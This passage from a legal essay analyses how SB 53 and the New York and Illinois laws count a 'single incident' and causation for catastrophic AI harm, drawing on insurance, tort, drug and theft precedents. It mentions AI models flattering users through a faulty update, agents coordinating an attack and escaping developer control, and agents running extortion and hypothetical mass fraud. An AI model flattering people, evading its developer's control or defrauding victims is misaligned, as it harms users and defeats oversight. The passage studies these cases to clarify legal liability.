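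Unlike section 1369, SB 53 does not require a sudden event or a single place. That is a reason to think that a single incident can last for some time and do harm in many places, but only a modest one, since nothing suggests that the drafters of SB 53 had section 1369 in mind.

### Release, update, campaign or conversation

Suppose a frontier model has harmed many people. A lawyer who wants to count the harms together could argue that the incident was the model's release, a faulty update, or one operator's campaign. The developer's lawyer would argue that each conversation was a separate incident. The tests give different results for these four possible incidents.

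| Proposed incident | Cause test (California, Illinois) | Event test (New York) | *Abraham* | *Allen* | Section 1369 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | One, if the release is the relevant cause | Many | Possibly one | Many | No |
| One faulty update | Probably one | One if it acts everywhere at once; otherwise many | One | Possibly one | No, unless the deaths are in one place |
| One operator's campaign | One, if the plan is the relevant cause | Many, unless the attacks run together | One, if nothing interrupts it | Many, if the attacks are separate | Only an attack that kills 75 people in one place |
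| One conversation | One | Usually one | One | One | Only if it leads to a sudden accident in one place |

An effect test would count each victim as a separate incident in every row. The AI laws can't mean that, because no incident could then reach the threshold of 50 people.

If a model's release counted as the incident, harms spread across many people could be counted together, but the single-incident requirement would exclude almost nothing. Everything a public model does to its users follows from its release, so all the harm it ever did would arise from one incident. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a word of a statute with no effect.

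The structure of the sentence also counts against treating a model's release as the incident. Deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to others, already appears in the sentence as one of the developer's activities that may contribute to the harm. The incident comes later and must involve the model "doing" one of the listed things, whereas releasing a model is something the developer does.

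On April 25, 2025, a single OpenAI update affected a vast number of people. It changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. The new version was excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas, and by OpenAI's account it also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and soon restored the earlier version. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

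Flattery is not listed conduct, so this episode could not have been a catastrophe under the later laws even if it had ruined hundreds of lives. But it is a useful test of how to count harms, because the change had a single author, date and fault and lasted a few days. Under *Safeco*, the injuries would be one occurrence because they would come from the same negligent act. An update is a better candidate for a single incident than a model's release, because counting by update would still exclude most of the harm a model does over its lifetime.

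Under New York's test, the update that made the model flattering looks more like *General Electric*. People used the model in separate conversations, on different days and with different troubles, and what happened next depended on what each of them typed and did. Because those choices came between the update and the harm, it is natural to say that a single mistake led to many incidents. But the asbestos claims in *General Electric* covered decades and the update lasted days, so a judge who cared mostly about closeness in time might disagree.

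Some faulty updates are easier to classify as one incident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most people would call this one incident, because the file did the same thing to every machine at almost the same time, regardless of what the owners were doing. If an update caused a frontier model to attack its customers' systems in the same way, the attacks would probably count as one incident under both New York's and California's tests.

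**One operator's campaign.** The attack on Hugging Face shows how lawyers and officials use the word "incident" when nothing depends on its definition. About 700 AI agents carried out the attack, according to Mission Local. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that it took roughly two and a half days and that the agents coordinated with each other. Despite the number of agents, the state treats it as one attack, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs call it "this incident", and Arnold and Llerena analyze it as one incident.

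But the state does not treat OpenAI's other losses of control as part of the same incident, even though it blames these failures on a common cause, the company's habit of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It lists attacks on other targets separately and adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a common cause were enough to make one incident, those losses of control would all be one incident, but the attorney general's lawyers do not describe them that way. The lawyers were not interpreting SB 53 and had no reason to choose the word "incident" carefully. Still, a court starts with a word's ordinary meaning, and careful people ordinarily use "incident" as the lawyers did.

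A coordinated attack by many agents on one target is one incident, even if it lasts for days. A campaign against many targets is harder to classify. Ordinary speakers may well call the attacks one incident if they all come at once from one command. If they come weeks apart, like the twenty weekly hospital attacks, a plan connects them, but the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" makes it hard to argue that a plan is enough to make them one incident in California.

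Counting each conversation as a separate incident is reasonable for ordinary chats but too narrow as a general rule. A developer's lawyer would favor it because few conversations hurt more than one or two people. But a terrorist who gets a model's help to make a pathogen would probably need many conversations over months. If each one were a separate incident, the developer could argue that no single incident killed anyone, even though legislators plainly meant the weapons item to cover this case.

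### The strongest reading

The weapons item also shows that the harm can be diffuse. If someone releases an engineered virus in an airport, people may die months later and on every continent, and doctors may be unable to trace a given patient's infection back to the airport. The deaths would still arise from a single incident. The statute requires a single incident but sets no limit on how far or how long the harm from it may spread.

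A single incident is therefore best read as one continuous episode in which a model engages in listed conduct, together with whatever people do as part of that episode. It can involve several agents, conversations or targets, and victims in any location, as long as there is no significant break between the acts. Separate episodes remain separate incidents even if they share a model, a fault or a plan.

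Under this reading, the word "single" excludes some cases, which it doesn't under a reading based on release. This reading also allows one incident to have more than 50 victims, which an effect test does not. It fits how people talk about the Hugging Face attack. It is close to New York's event test and to *Allen*, and it is compatible with the California and Illinois cause tests if the judge picks a cause near the harm, as the court did with the mercury spills.

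A lawyer for the victims would object that SB 53 instructs courts to construe it "liberally" to carry out its purposes. A judge who took that seriously might count a faulty update, or a campaign with short pauses, as one incident. The word "involving" helps this argument, because an incident "involving" a model's conduct could include more than that conduct, such as the developer's earlier mistake. But a court has to look for those purposes in the act, and the legislators' findings do not mention small harms to large numbers of people. The instruction can decide a close case, but it would be a strange basis for counting a year of unconnected conversations as one incident.

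No one knows how long a break has to be before one episode becomes two. The agents' two and a half days at Hugging Face look like one incident, while twenty weeks of hospital attacks look like twenty incidents. Suppose a model attacked a hospital every night for a week, using the same stolen passwords. A judge in California might see one uninterrupted cause. A judge in New York might see seven incidents, based on the case of the two walls that fell 50 minutes apart.

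## How must the model have contributed to the harm?

Suppose a frontier model, acting on its own, attacks the computers of a group of hospitals in one night. This is a single incident and a cyberattack, so the remaining question is how many people it killed. Of the 10,000 patients in these hospitals, 500 would normally have died. After the attack, 600 die. Scans come late, drug orders go missing and ambulances drive further, but no doctor can identify the 100 patients who would otherwise have lived.

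The problem in this invented example also occurs in practice. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. They based the estimate on a comparison of death rates and could not identify which patients the attacks had killed.

Whether the 100 deaths count depends on the words "materially contribute", which all three states use.

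### Before the harm and after it

Causation matters at two times under California's act. The first is when a developer assesses whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths. Nobody has died yet, so the only possible evidence is an estimate. The act doesn't require the developer to know who the victims would be, so statistical deaths can count at this stage, provided they would arise from a single incident involving listed conduct.

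Harm spread thinly over many people is in one respect easier to foresee than a sudden disaster. In the example of the million users, medical advice raises each person's risk of dying by one in ten thousand. The expected number of extra deaths is 100, and if the risks are independent, the chance of 50 or fewer is below one in a million. A virus that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, and would kill 100,000 people if it did, also has an expected death toll of 100, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies. The definition concerns the risk of crossing the threshold, so the medical advice would easily pass this part of the test, though it fails the part about conduct. The virus would pass this part only if a one-in-a-thousand risk is "material".

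Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly covers any "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds somewhat less demanding than "material".

The second time is after something has gone wrong, when the developer has to decide whether to report it. One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which requires that harm has occurred, not just that it was forecast. Legislators narrowed some of the other kinds during drafting to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt in the more than 80 alleged losses of control during OpenAI's testing, none of them was reportable on that ground, regardless of what they revealed about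 future danger.

The states also differ on how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before the reporting deadline starts to run. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. Reasonable belief and discovery are at most hours apart after an explosion, but they could be years apart for deaths that appear only in statistics, because a first analysis may show that the harm is likely long before anyone can confirm it.

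### But-for causes and substantial factors

The act doesn't define "materially contribute", so a California judge would probably look to the state's law on injuries, where courts have argued about causation for more than a century.

The simplest test is the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The test works badly when an injury has more than one sufficient cause. If two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough, neither person is a but-for cause, and both could escape blame.

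California uses a broader test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction, describes such a factor as "more than a remote or trivial factor" and says it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway, which restores the but-for test for ordinary cases. The council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells juries that a negligent defendant can't escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor.

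The leading case on how small a factor can be is the California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997). Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years, often in clouds of asbestos dust, and smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30. He died of lung cancer in 1988, three months after suing 19 companies, and his wife and daughter continued the case as a wrongful death claim. Nearly all the companies settled, but Owens-Illinois, which had made one brand of asbestos insulation for ten years, did not. The jury assigned it 1.2% of the fault, and it had to pay about $179,000.

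No scientist could say whose asbestos fibers had started the tumor, and the court held that the family didn't have to prove this. They had to show, to a reasonable medical probability, that the company's product was a substantial factor in Rutherford's *risk* of developing cancer. That contribution only had to be "more than negligible or theoretical".

"Materially contribute" most resembles this substantial-factor test. Both ask about a contribution, allow for other causes and leave out trivial ones. On that reading, a model that finds the weakness through which hackers enter a hospital has materially contributed to the harm, even if the hackers also needed stolen passwords and the hospital had neglected its backups. (The incident would still have to involve listed conduct.)

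The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 required a developer's activity to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. If another person had inflicted the harm, three more conditions applied: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The 2026 amendments replaced all this with California's wording, "materially contribute". I'd be surprised if a judge gave much weight to the argument that the new wording must therefore mean something other than "substantial factor", since the legislators replaced the entire article and not just the wording on causation.

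In practice, the change makes it easier to connect a developer with harm that someone else inflicts, because a stranger's crime no longer has to be a probable consequence of what the developer did.

### What the exclusions remove

The exclusion for public information works like a rough but-for test. If a poisoner could have found the same instructions in a library, the model arguably made no difference, and the risk doesn't count. But the exclusion depends only on whether the information was accessible in a similar form, not on whether this poisoner would have found or understood it. A model that saves an incompetent person a year of searching may have been necessary for the harm and still fall within the exclusion.

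The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, not actions it takes. If a model hacks into a hospital's computers by itself, the exclusion does not apply, even if hacking manuals are on sale.

The exclusion for other software removes very little. Suppose a hospital's software uses a frontier model to write letters to patients, and a separate program in the same package miscalculates drug doses. The model didn't contribute to the overdoses, so they don't count. If the model had supplied the wrong patient weights, it would have contributed, and the exclusion would not apply.

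### Can it cause the harm, and did it?

When people sue over a drug or a chemical, courts usually divide causation into two parts. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway.

Studies of large groups can establish general causation, and some courts also use them for specific causation by asking whether the product at least doubled the risk. If 10 people in a group fall ill where 5 would have done so anyway, the product accounts for half of the cases. Without other information, the chance that it caused any one case is 50%. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the risk must have more than doubled. In general, if a product multiplies a risk by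 *R*, it accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases, which is more than half when *R* is greater than 2.

A federal appeals court applied this rule to California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. Other courts treat a doubled risk as useful evidence but not as a requirement, because facts about the individual can change the odds. A lung cancer patient who never smoked, for example, has a better case against an asbestos company than the average figures suggest. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have also criticized the formula because it counts extra cases and may miss those in which a product brought forward an illness that would have come later.

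In the hospital example, the attack multiplies the risk of death by 1.2 and accounts for 100 of the 600 deaths, so the chance that it killed any particular patient is one in six. A court that requires a doubled risk could reject the claims of all 600 families.

*Rutherford* wouldn't necessarily help the hospital families. An earlier jury had already decided that asbestos caused Rutherford's cancer, so the remaining question was whose asbestos had contributed. The families can't get past that earlier question of cause. The court also limited its rule to asbestos-related cancers, which have their own jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025). Elsewhere, a commentary on JD Supra notes, showing that a product increased the risk of injury has traditionally not been enough.

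The California Supreme Court went further toward basing liability on statistics in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumor on her mother's use of DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she couldn't tell which of them had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

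Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably "played no role whatever" in the plaintiff's injury. The majority accepted errors in individual cases because, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

*Sindell* would rarely solve the problem with AI models, because it helps victims who know the product but not the maker, and chat records usually show which model a person used. Victims instead lack proof that the model made a difference. But the *Sindell* majority was willing to get individual cases wrong if the totals were right, and that approach fits SB 53 rather well because no victim sues under the act. If the state sought a penalty for an unreported incident, it would have to prove that more than 50 people had died or suffered serious injury, but arguably would not have to identify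 them. In the hospital example, if 500 is the right baseline, the margin of error puts the number of extra deaths between about 53 and 147, so the state could narrowly prove its case even though no family could prove its own.

### A hypothetical rise of 1%

Unlike the hospital attack, diffuse harm has no date, no place and no large effect on any one person, and even the total harm is much harder to prove.

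Suppose a model has 100 million users, whose suicide rate without it would be 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the US average. The expected number of suicides would then be 14,000 a year. If the model raised the rate by 1%, it would add 140 deaths a year, nearly three times the threshold. Whether real chatbots have any such effect is a separate question, as is whether such deaths could form a single incident.

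An increase of 140 suicides would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the number varies from year to year even if nothing changes. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 14,000 expected suicides, that is about 118, so an increase of 140 is only 1.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an increase at least that large in about one year out of eight.

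Real suicide rates vary more than this, because they also depend on things like unemployment and access to guns. Suicides in the United States rose by almost 5% between 2020 and 2021, from about 46,000 to 48,000. A 1% effect could easily go unnoticed in a change of that size.

The table shows how quickly detection gets easier as the effect grows. The last column gives the number of people a researcher would need in each half of a one-year randomized trial for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

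| Rise in suicide rate | Extra deaths a year | Size compared with chance variation | Chance that the model caused a given user's suicide | People needed in each half of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 51 | 0.4 standard deviations | 0.4% | 8.5 billion |
| 1% | 140 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.1 billion |
| 10% | 1,400 | 12 | 9% | 12 million |
| 100% | 14,000 | 118 | 50% | 170,000 |

Detecting the smallest death toll that crosses the threshold would require a trial with more participants than there are people on Earth. An effect large enough to satisfy a court that asks whether the risk doubled would kill 14,000 people a year, more than 270 times the threshold. A wide range of effects between these two sizes would be catastrophic in total, but no individual victim's family could prove that the effect caused their relative's death.

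Counting the extra deaths is more sensible than treating the model as a contributor to every user's suicide. A lawyer might argue from *Rutherford* that if 1.2% of the fault was enough there, a 1% increase in risk is a material contribution to each death. But the 1.2% was a share of the blame among parties that had all added to the asbestos Rutherford breathed, while the 1% is the chance that the model made any difference at all to a given suicide. The argument would also attribute all 14,140 deaths to a model that caused 140 of them.

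### What could detect it

With five or six years of data, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a 1% rise in the total if they knew the baseline exactly. They would never know it exactly, because recessions, new drugs and new models would change it during those years.

Researchers could compare users with people who don't use the model, which would account for nationwide changes. But people who confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier or more depressed, and others may use one because they are young and work with computers. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but seldom well enough to trust a result of 1%.

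Randomization avoids this, and developers are unusually well placed to do it. A company that releases an update in stages can choose at random who gets it first, then compare the groups. With 100 million users, a one-year experiment could easily detect a 10% rise in suicides, if the company had permission to match accounts to death records and was able to do it. Detecting a 1% rise would take more than 20 years.

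A trial could instead measure something more common than death, such as suicidal thoughts. About 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. Detecting a 1% relative rise in that figure would take about three million people in each group, and a large developer could run a trial of that size. But suicidal thoughts are not deaths or serious injuries, so someone would still have to estimate how many deaths the rise implied. That estimate might be good enough for a risk assessment, but it would be weaker evidence that an incident had already killed more than 50 people.

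A chat record showing that a model discouraged someone from calling for help an hour before their death is far more informative about that case than an average. Fifty-one such records could show what a trial of a billion people could not. But chat records would miss any harm that works gradually, such as by leaving people a little more isolated.

Developers hold most of this evidence, and the law gives them little reason to look for it. They must report an incident only once they discover it, and the act doesn't require them to study death rates among users. Outsiders may struggle to get the data. Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) that, in the Hugging Face case, California alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

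### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx has already caused harm on this scale that is visible only in statistics. Merck began selling it in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. Heart attacks are common among the older people who need painkillers, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had no particular reason to suspect the drug.

The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those who took Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those who took an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made Vioxx look dangerous by comparison. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the results couldn't rule this out.

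A second trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. It followed about 2,600 people to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes or similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. After adjusting for how long people were in the trial, the risk on Vioxx was 1.92 times the risk on the placebo, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 3.1. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

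The trial needed so few people because the effect was large and the events were common. In the placebo group, they occurred at a yearly rate of about 780 per 100,000, more than 50 times the suicide rate in the hypothetical case. The trial established that Vioxx could cause heart attacks and strokes, but it did not directly show any extra deaths, because about the same number of people died in each group.

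The death toll comes from multiplying such risks by the number of people who took the drug. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, first estimated that Vioxx had led to about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. In 2005 Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Graham had told the Senate that 30% to 40% of those affected probably died, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Merck disputed these estimates, which depend heavily on assumptions about doses and on which study one trusts. But even if the estimated number of deaths were a hundred times too high, the true number would still be more than 50.

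The totals counted for much less in court. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict for the family of Leonel Garza, who had a history of heart disease and had taken Vioxx for less than a month. The court required reliable studies showing a doubled risk in people like Garza, and found that the family had none. By then Merck had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

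Years of sales to millions of patients would not be a single incident under the AI laws, and selling a drug is not listed conduct. The history still shows how much the reporting rules could matter. Under a rule like California's, which requires developers to report only what they have discovered, a company in Merck's position could have argued until 2004 that the evidence was ambiguous. That argument would have been hard to sustain after the trial in 2000 under New York's "reasonable belief" standard.

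## Could mass fraud meet the threshold?

Fraud losses avoid most of the problems of proof that made the Vioxx deaths hard to count. Victims usually find out that their money is gone, and bank records show how much they lost and when. If a million people each lose $1,200, an investigator can add the losses up to $1.2 billion without a control group or a baseline.

Fraud also fits the wording of the definition better than any other diffuse harm. Theft by false pretense is listed conduct, and stolen money is a loss of property, whether it was cash, a bank balance or cryptocurrency. California's Penal Code, as the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2943* (2024) summarizes it, makes it theft to defraud someone "knowingly and designedly" of money, labor or property by a false representation. (Stolen labor is harder to fit into SB 53, which counts only property.)

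The word "knowingly" could be hard to apply to a model. SB 53 covers conduct that would be theft if a human did it, so nobody has to prove that the model had a guilty mind, but a court still has to decide what the imaginary human knew. An adviser who recommends a worthless fund by mistake isn't a thief, unlike one who invents the fund. If a model misreads a web page and sells a million people shares in a company that doesn't exist, its developer could argue that a human in its place would have made an honest mistake. Records of the model's reasoning would probably be the best evidence either way.

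Even a deliberate fraud must also meet the rest of the definition. A frontier model must have materially contributed to it with no meaningful human oversight, and the losses must come from one incident.

### How much money fraud takes

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. People reported losing $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses.

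The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. It had no such category in 2023 or 2024. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. In these scams, criminals use AI to fake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment, or to keep up thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

The $893 million is a poor measure of theft by AI models. It includes scams in which AI was used only to clone a voice for one phone call and people did everything else, and it counts the whole loss, however small AI's part. It also misses many losses, because the FBI itself says many victims don't realize how far AI was involved, and AARP (2026), the organization for older Americans, notes that much fraud goes unreported.

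None of these totals comes from a single scheme. The $17.7 billion is more than 17 times the threshold, but it comes from 452,868 complaints about mostly unrelated frauds. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone accounted for $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes most of it to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to work the scams. Losses from all AI-related complaints that year totaled less than $1 billion.

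A single fraud scheme would need roughly 26,000 victims to pass $1 billion in losses if each lost about $39,000, the average loss reported in fraud complaints. At the average for AI-related investment complaints, about $145,000, it would need about 7,000 victims. These averages are probably higher than the true average losses, because someone who loses $50 may not bother to complain.

A fraud that takes $1,200 from each of a million people isn't far-fetched. OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency, took more than $4 billion from at least 3.5 million people between late 2014 and late 2016, according to US prosecutors. That is about $1,100 each. However, OneCoin's organizers relied on human recruiters, and no AI model could have been responsible for the fraud.

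### Who was in charge?

Extortion is also listed conduct, and the best-known case of AI-run extortion became public in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that Claude analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to set the ransom amounts, then wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic said Claude also made tactical decisions, such as which data to steal.

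Still, a person chose extortion, directed the agent and stood to collect the money. Some demands reached about $500,000, but even if all 17 organizations had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the law's threshold.

The same report, Anthropic (2025), describes a bot for romance scams, a store for stolen card details and services that made fake identities. In each case, AI supplied a tool or service to human criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned copying a model's abilities,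 not fraud. Writing a convincing lie doesn't take the strongest model, so some frauds may use models too small for the laws to cover.

The most autonomous criminal campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 was espionage, not fraud. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, but a human approving the move from scouting a target to breaking into it surely qualifies.

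A harder case is a gang that starts a fraud agent and then checks only its own bank balance. The balance doesn't show what the agent is doing to people, so a court could reasonably find that the gang exercises no oversight. If the gang reads a sample of the messages each day and adjusts the script, it is supervising the agent. The gang's approval of the fraud doesn't change this, because the statute doesn't require supervision to be well intentioned.

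A fraud falls outside the definition if the gang supervises the model closely, but the same fraud may fall inside it if the gang leaves the model unsupervised, even though the victims lose the same amount. This odd result makes more sense if the legislators were concerned about models that nobody controls, as their findings suggest.

A supervised fraud probably doesn't qualify as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" either. Criminals often have to trick a model into ignoring its developer's safeguards, and the state could argue that a model which then obeys the criminal has evaded the developer's control. But it is more natural to say that the criminal evaded the safeguards and the model is still doing what its user wants. The state's argument would also make the oversight test nearly pointless, since any fraud that got past a developer's safeguards would qualify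 without it.

### One agent and a million victims

Someone could build an agent on a frontier model, tell it to make money and leave it unsupervised. Suppose the agent invents an investment fund and persuades a million people to put in $1,200 each. The losses total $1.2 billion, and the agent clearly contributed to them because it told all the lies, so the only remaining requirement is that the harm come from a single incident.

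Whether a mass fraud counts as a single incident depends largely on how long it takes. If many copies of the agent work at once and collect all the money between Friday and Sunday, the fraud is one continuous episode and probably a single incident. But the copies would together have to take money from about 230 people a minute, and banks might well notice that many payments going to a new fund, so this version may also be the easiest to stop.

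Over a year, the same agent would need only one victim every 32 seconds. Unlike a human gang, it would never pause. If a single incident means one episode without a significant break, a lawyer for the state could argue that the whole year counts as one.

That argument is probably wrong. A year of uninterrupted fraud is a clear example of a "course of conduct", but legislators removed that phrase from SB 53 before it passed. A judge who followed *Allen v. Boeing* would look for a single happening, and a New York judge who borrowed the state's insurance test would probably treat each deception as its own event. Even if the year did count as one incident, losses would pass $1 billion only with victim number 833,334, in about the tenth month, and until then the developer could say that it had no catastrophe to report.

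Real investment scams are closer to the slow version. As the FBI describes them, criminals start with a text message or a dating app, move to private chat and steer the victim to a fake trading platform. The platform shows invented profits so that the victim will put in more money, and when the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. An agent could begin a million such conversations on the same morning, but they would end on different days, and some people would pay several times.

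### California's rule for adding up thefts

California courts have argued for decades about when many takings count as one theft. The question usually matters because adding the takings together can turn petty theft into grand theft, which can be a felony. The line between the two is now $950.

Chief Justice Gibson (1961) held in *People v. Bailey* that a jury could add a series of welfare payments together as one grand theft, even though each was below the $200 threshold then in force. Helen Bailey had told her county's welfare department that the man living with her was only a lodger, and she collected $3,064 between July 1956 and December 1957. The test was whether the takings shared "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan".

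Bailey had one victim, the county, but a later case was much more like mass fraud. Over about ten months, Columbia Research Corporation mailed thousands of Californians a brochure offering a free holiday, for which they had to send $15.95. In *People v. Columbia Research Corp*, Presiding Judge Ertola (1980) wrote that prosecutors could add up losses from different victims if the company had a single scheme and a single intent. This view carries limited weight as a precedent because the court dismissed the appeal on procedural grounds and addressed the question only in case a higher court disagreed about the procedure.

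In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result on different facts. The manager of a motorcycle dealership arranged 20 sham sales on 13 dates, mostly to different invented buyers. The court held that these were 20 thefts, even if they were part of one overarching scheme, because the manager had prepared new paperwork and formed a new intent each time. It explained Bailey's case as one fraudulent act followed by a series of payments. Justice Goodwin Liu added that using the same method repeatedly is different from acting on a single impulse.

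Legislators put Bailey's test into section 487 of the California Penal Code (2024), and since January 2025 the section has expressly covered related thefts from more than one person. Evidence of a single plan can include that the thefts involve the same defendant, are "substantially similar in nature" or occur within a 90-day period.

For the million-victim agent, the answer could depend on whether it tells everyone the same lie. If it publishes one false prospectus and a million people send money in response, it has committed one fraudulent act followed by many payments, as Bailey did. If it invents a separate story for each person, posing as a grandson to one and a tax inspector to another, the case looks more like *Whitmer*. A prosecutor could then charge a million grand thefts, since each loss of $1,200 is above $950. Much of what AI adds to fraud is the ability to personalize lies at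 low cost, which makes the fraud look less like a single theft.

Prosecutors could still argue that all the agent's stories were part of one plan. Under the amended section, the similarity of the thefts would count as some evidence of that.

### From counting thefts to counting incidents

The number of thefts under state law often differs from the number of incidents. A thief who takes wallets from twelve passengers in a train carriage may commit twelve thefts in what everyone would call one incident. Bailey's single theft lasted seventeen months, and few people would call that an incident. A lawyer could still fairly suggest using theft law to count incidents, because a court has to consult it anyway to decide whether the model's conduct would have been theft by a human.

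Bailey's test also has a different purpose from SB 53. It helps decide how severely to punish one thief, whereas SB 53 is about which dangers a developer should prepare for. That gives some reason to count incidents by agent. If one unsupervised agent robs a million people, the developer has one runaway system to stop, however many different lies it tells. This is a decent argument for treating the weekend fraud as one incident even if every victim heard a different story, but it doesn't explain how a year of frauds becomes a single incident.

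California's other theft rules make the broad reading harder to defend. Section 487 expressly lets prosecutors add up the value of "distinct but related acts", and of what an employee steals from an employer over any twelve months. Voters went further in November 2024 when they passed Proposition 36, which created § 490.3 of the California Penal Code (2024). That section lets prosecutors combine the value of several thefts in one charge. Before the vote, staff of the Senate's public safety committee said the measure would allow this for petty thefts "without a showing that the acts were connected".

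The California Department of Justice's *Proposition 36* (2024) explains that losses from separate felonies also count together toward a longer sentence if they arise from a "common scheme or plan". Both legislators and voters had therefore recently set rules for adding separate thefts together. SB 53, which passed less than a year after that vote, has no such rule.

The theft cases are therefore useful for deciding whether an agent followed one plan, but much less useful for deciding whether it caused one incident. If anything, they support a narrow reading, because under California law a group of acts can count as one theft and still be considered distinct acts. Judges in New York and Illinois would have less reason to use these cases, since those states have their own theft laws.

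### A thousand gangs with the same model

A thousand unconnected gangs could steal the same $1.2 billion if each used the same frontier model to take $1,200 from each of a thousand people, or $1.2 million per gang. The victims would be no better off than in the previous case, and the developer's safeguards would have failed far more often.

This version doesn't come close to the threshold. If the gangs supervise their agents, the frauds aren't listed conduct. If the agents run unsupervised, there are at least a thousand incidents, each causing about 0.1% of the necessary loss. They wouldn't count as one incident under Bailey's test, because the gangs share a tool but no intention or plan.

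A business that rents out a ready-made fraud agent, much as the romance scam bot served other people's scams, falls between the single agent and the thousand gangs. All the frauds would then depend on one seller and one piece of software. But the seller's plan is to collect rent, and each gang decides whom to rob and when, so sharing a supplier would not make their frauds one incident any more than sharing a model would. The exception might be a seller who secretly ran all the agents from one place and took the money for itself, since the gangs would then be little more than customers of one large fraud.

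| How the $1.2 billion fraud works | Supervision | Single incident? | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent robs a million people in a weekend | None | Probably | Probably |
| One agent robs a million people over a year | None | Probably not | Probably not |
| A thousand gangs direct their own agents | By each gang | No | No |
| A thousand gangs leave their agents alone | None | No | No |
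| A thousand gangs rent and direct one seller's agent | By each gang | Probably not | No |

The thousand gangs are the more likely problem for a developer trying to foresee harm. Many separate groups already commit fraud, and the total can grow without any one of them being very competent. A thousand small accounts may also be harder to spot than one huge operation. Yet developers don't have to assess this risk, even if they expect it to cost people more than $1 billion a year. Other laws, including consumer protection laws, may still apply to the frauds.

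### The Binance theft

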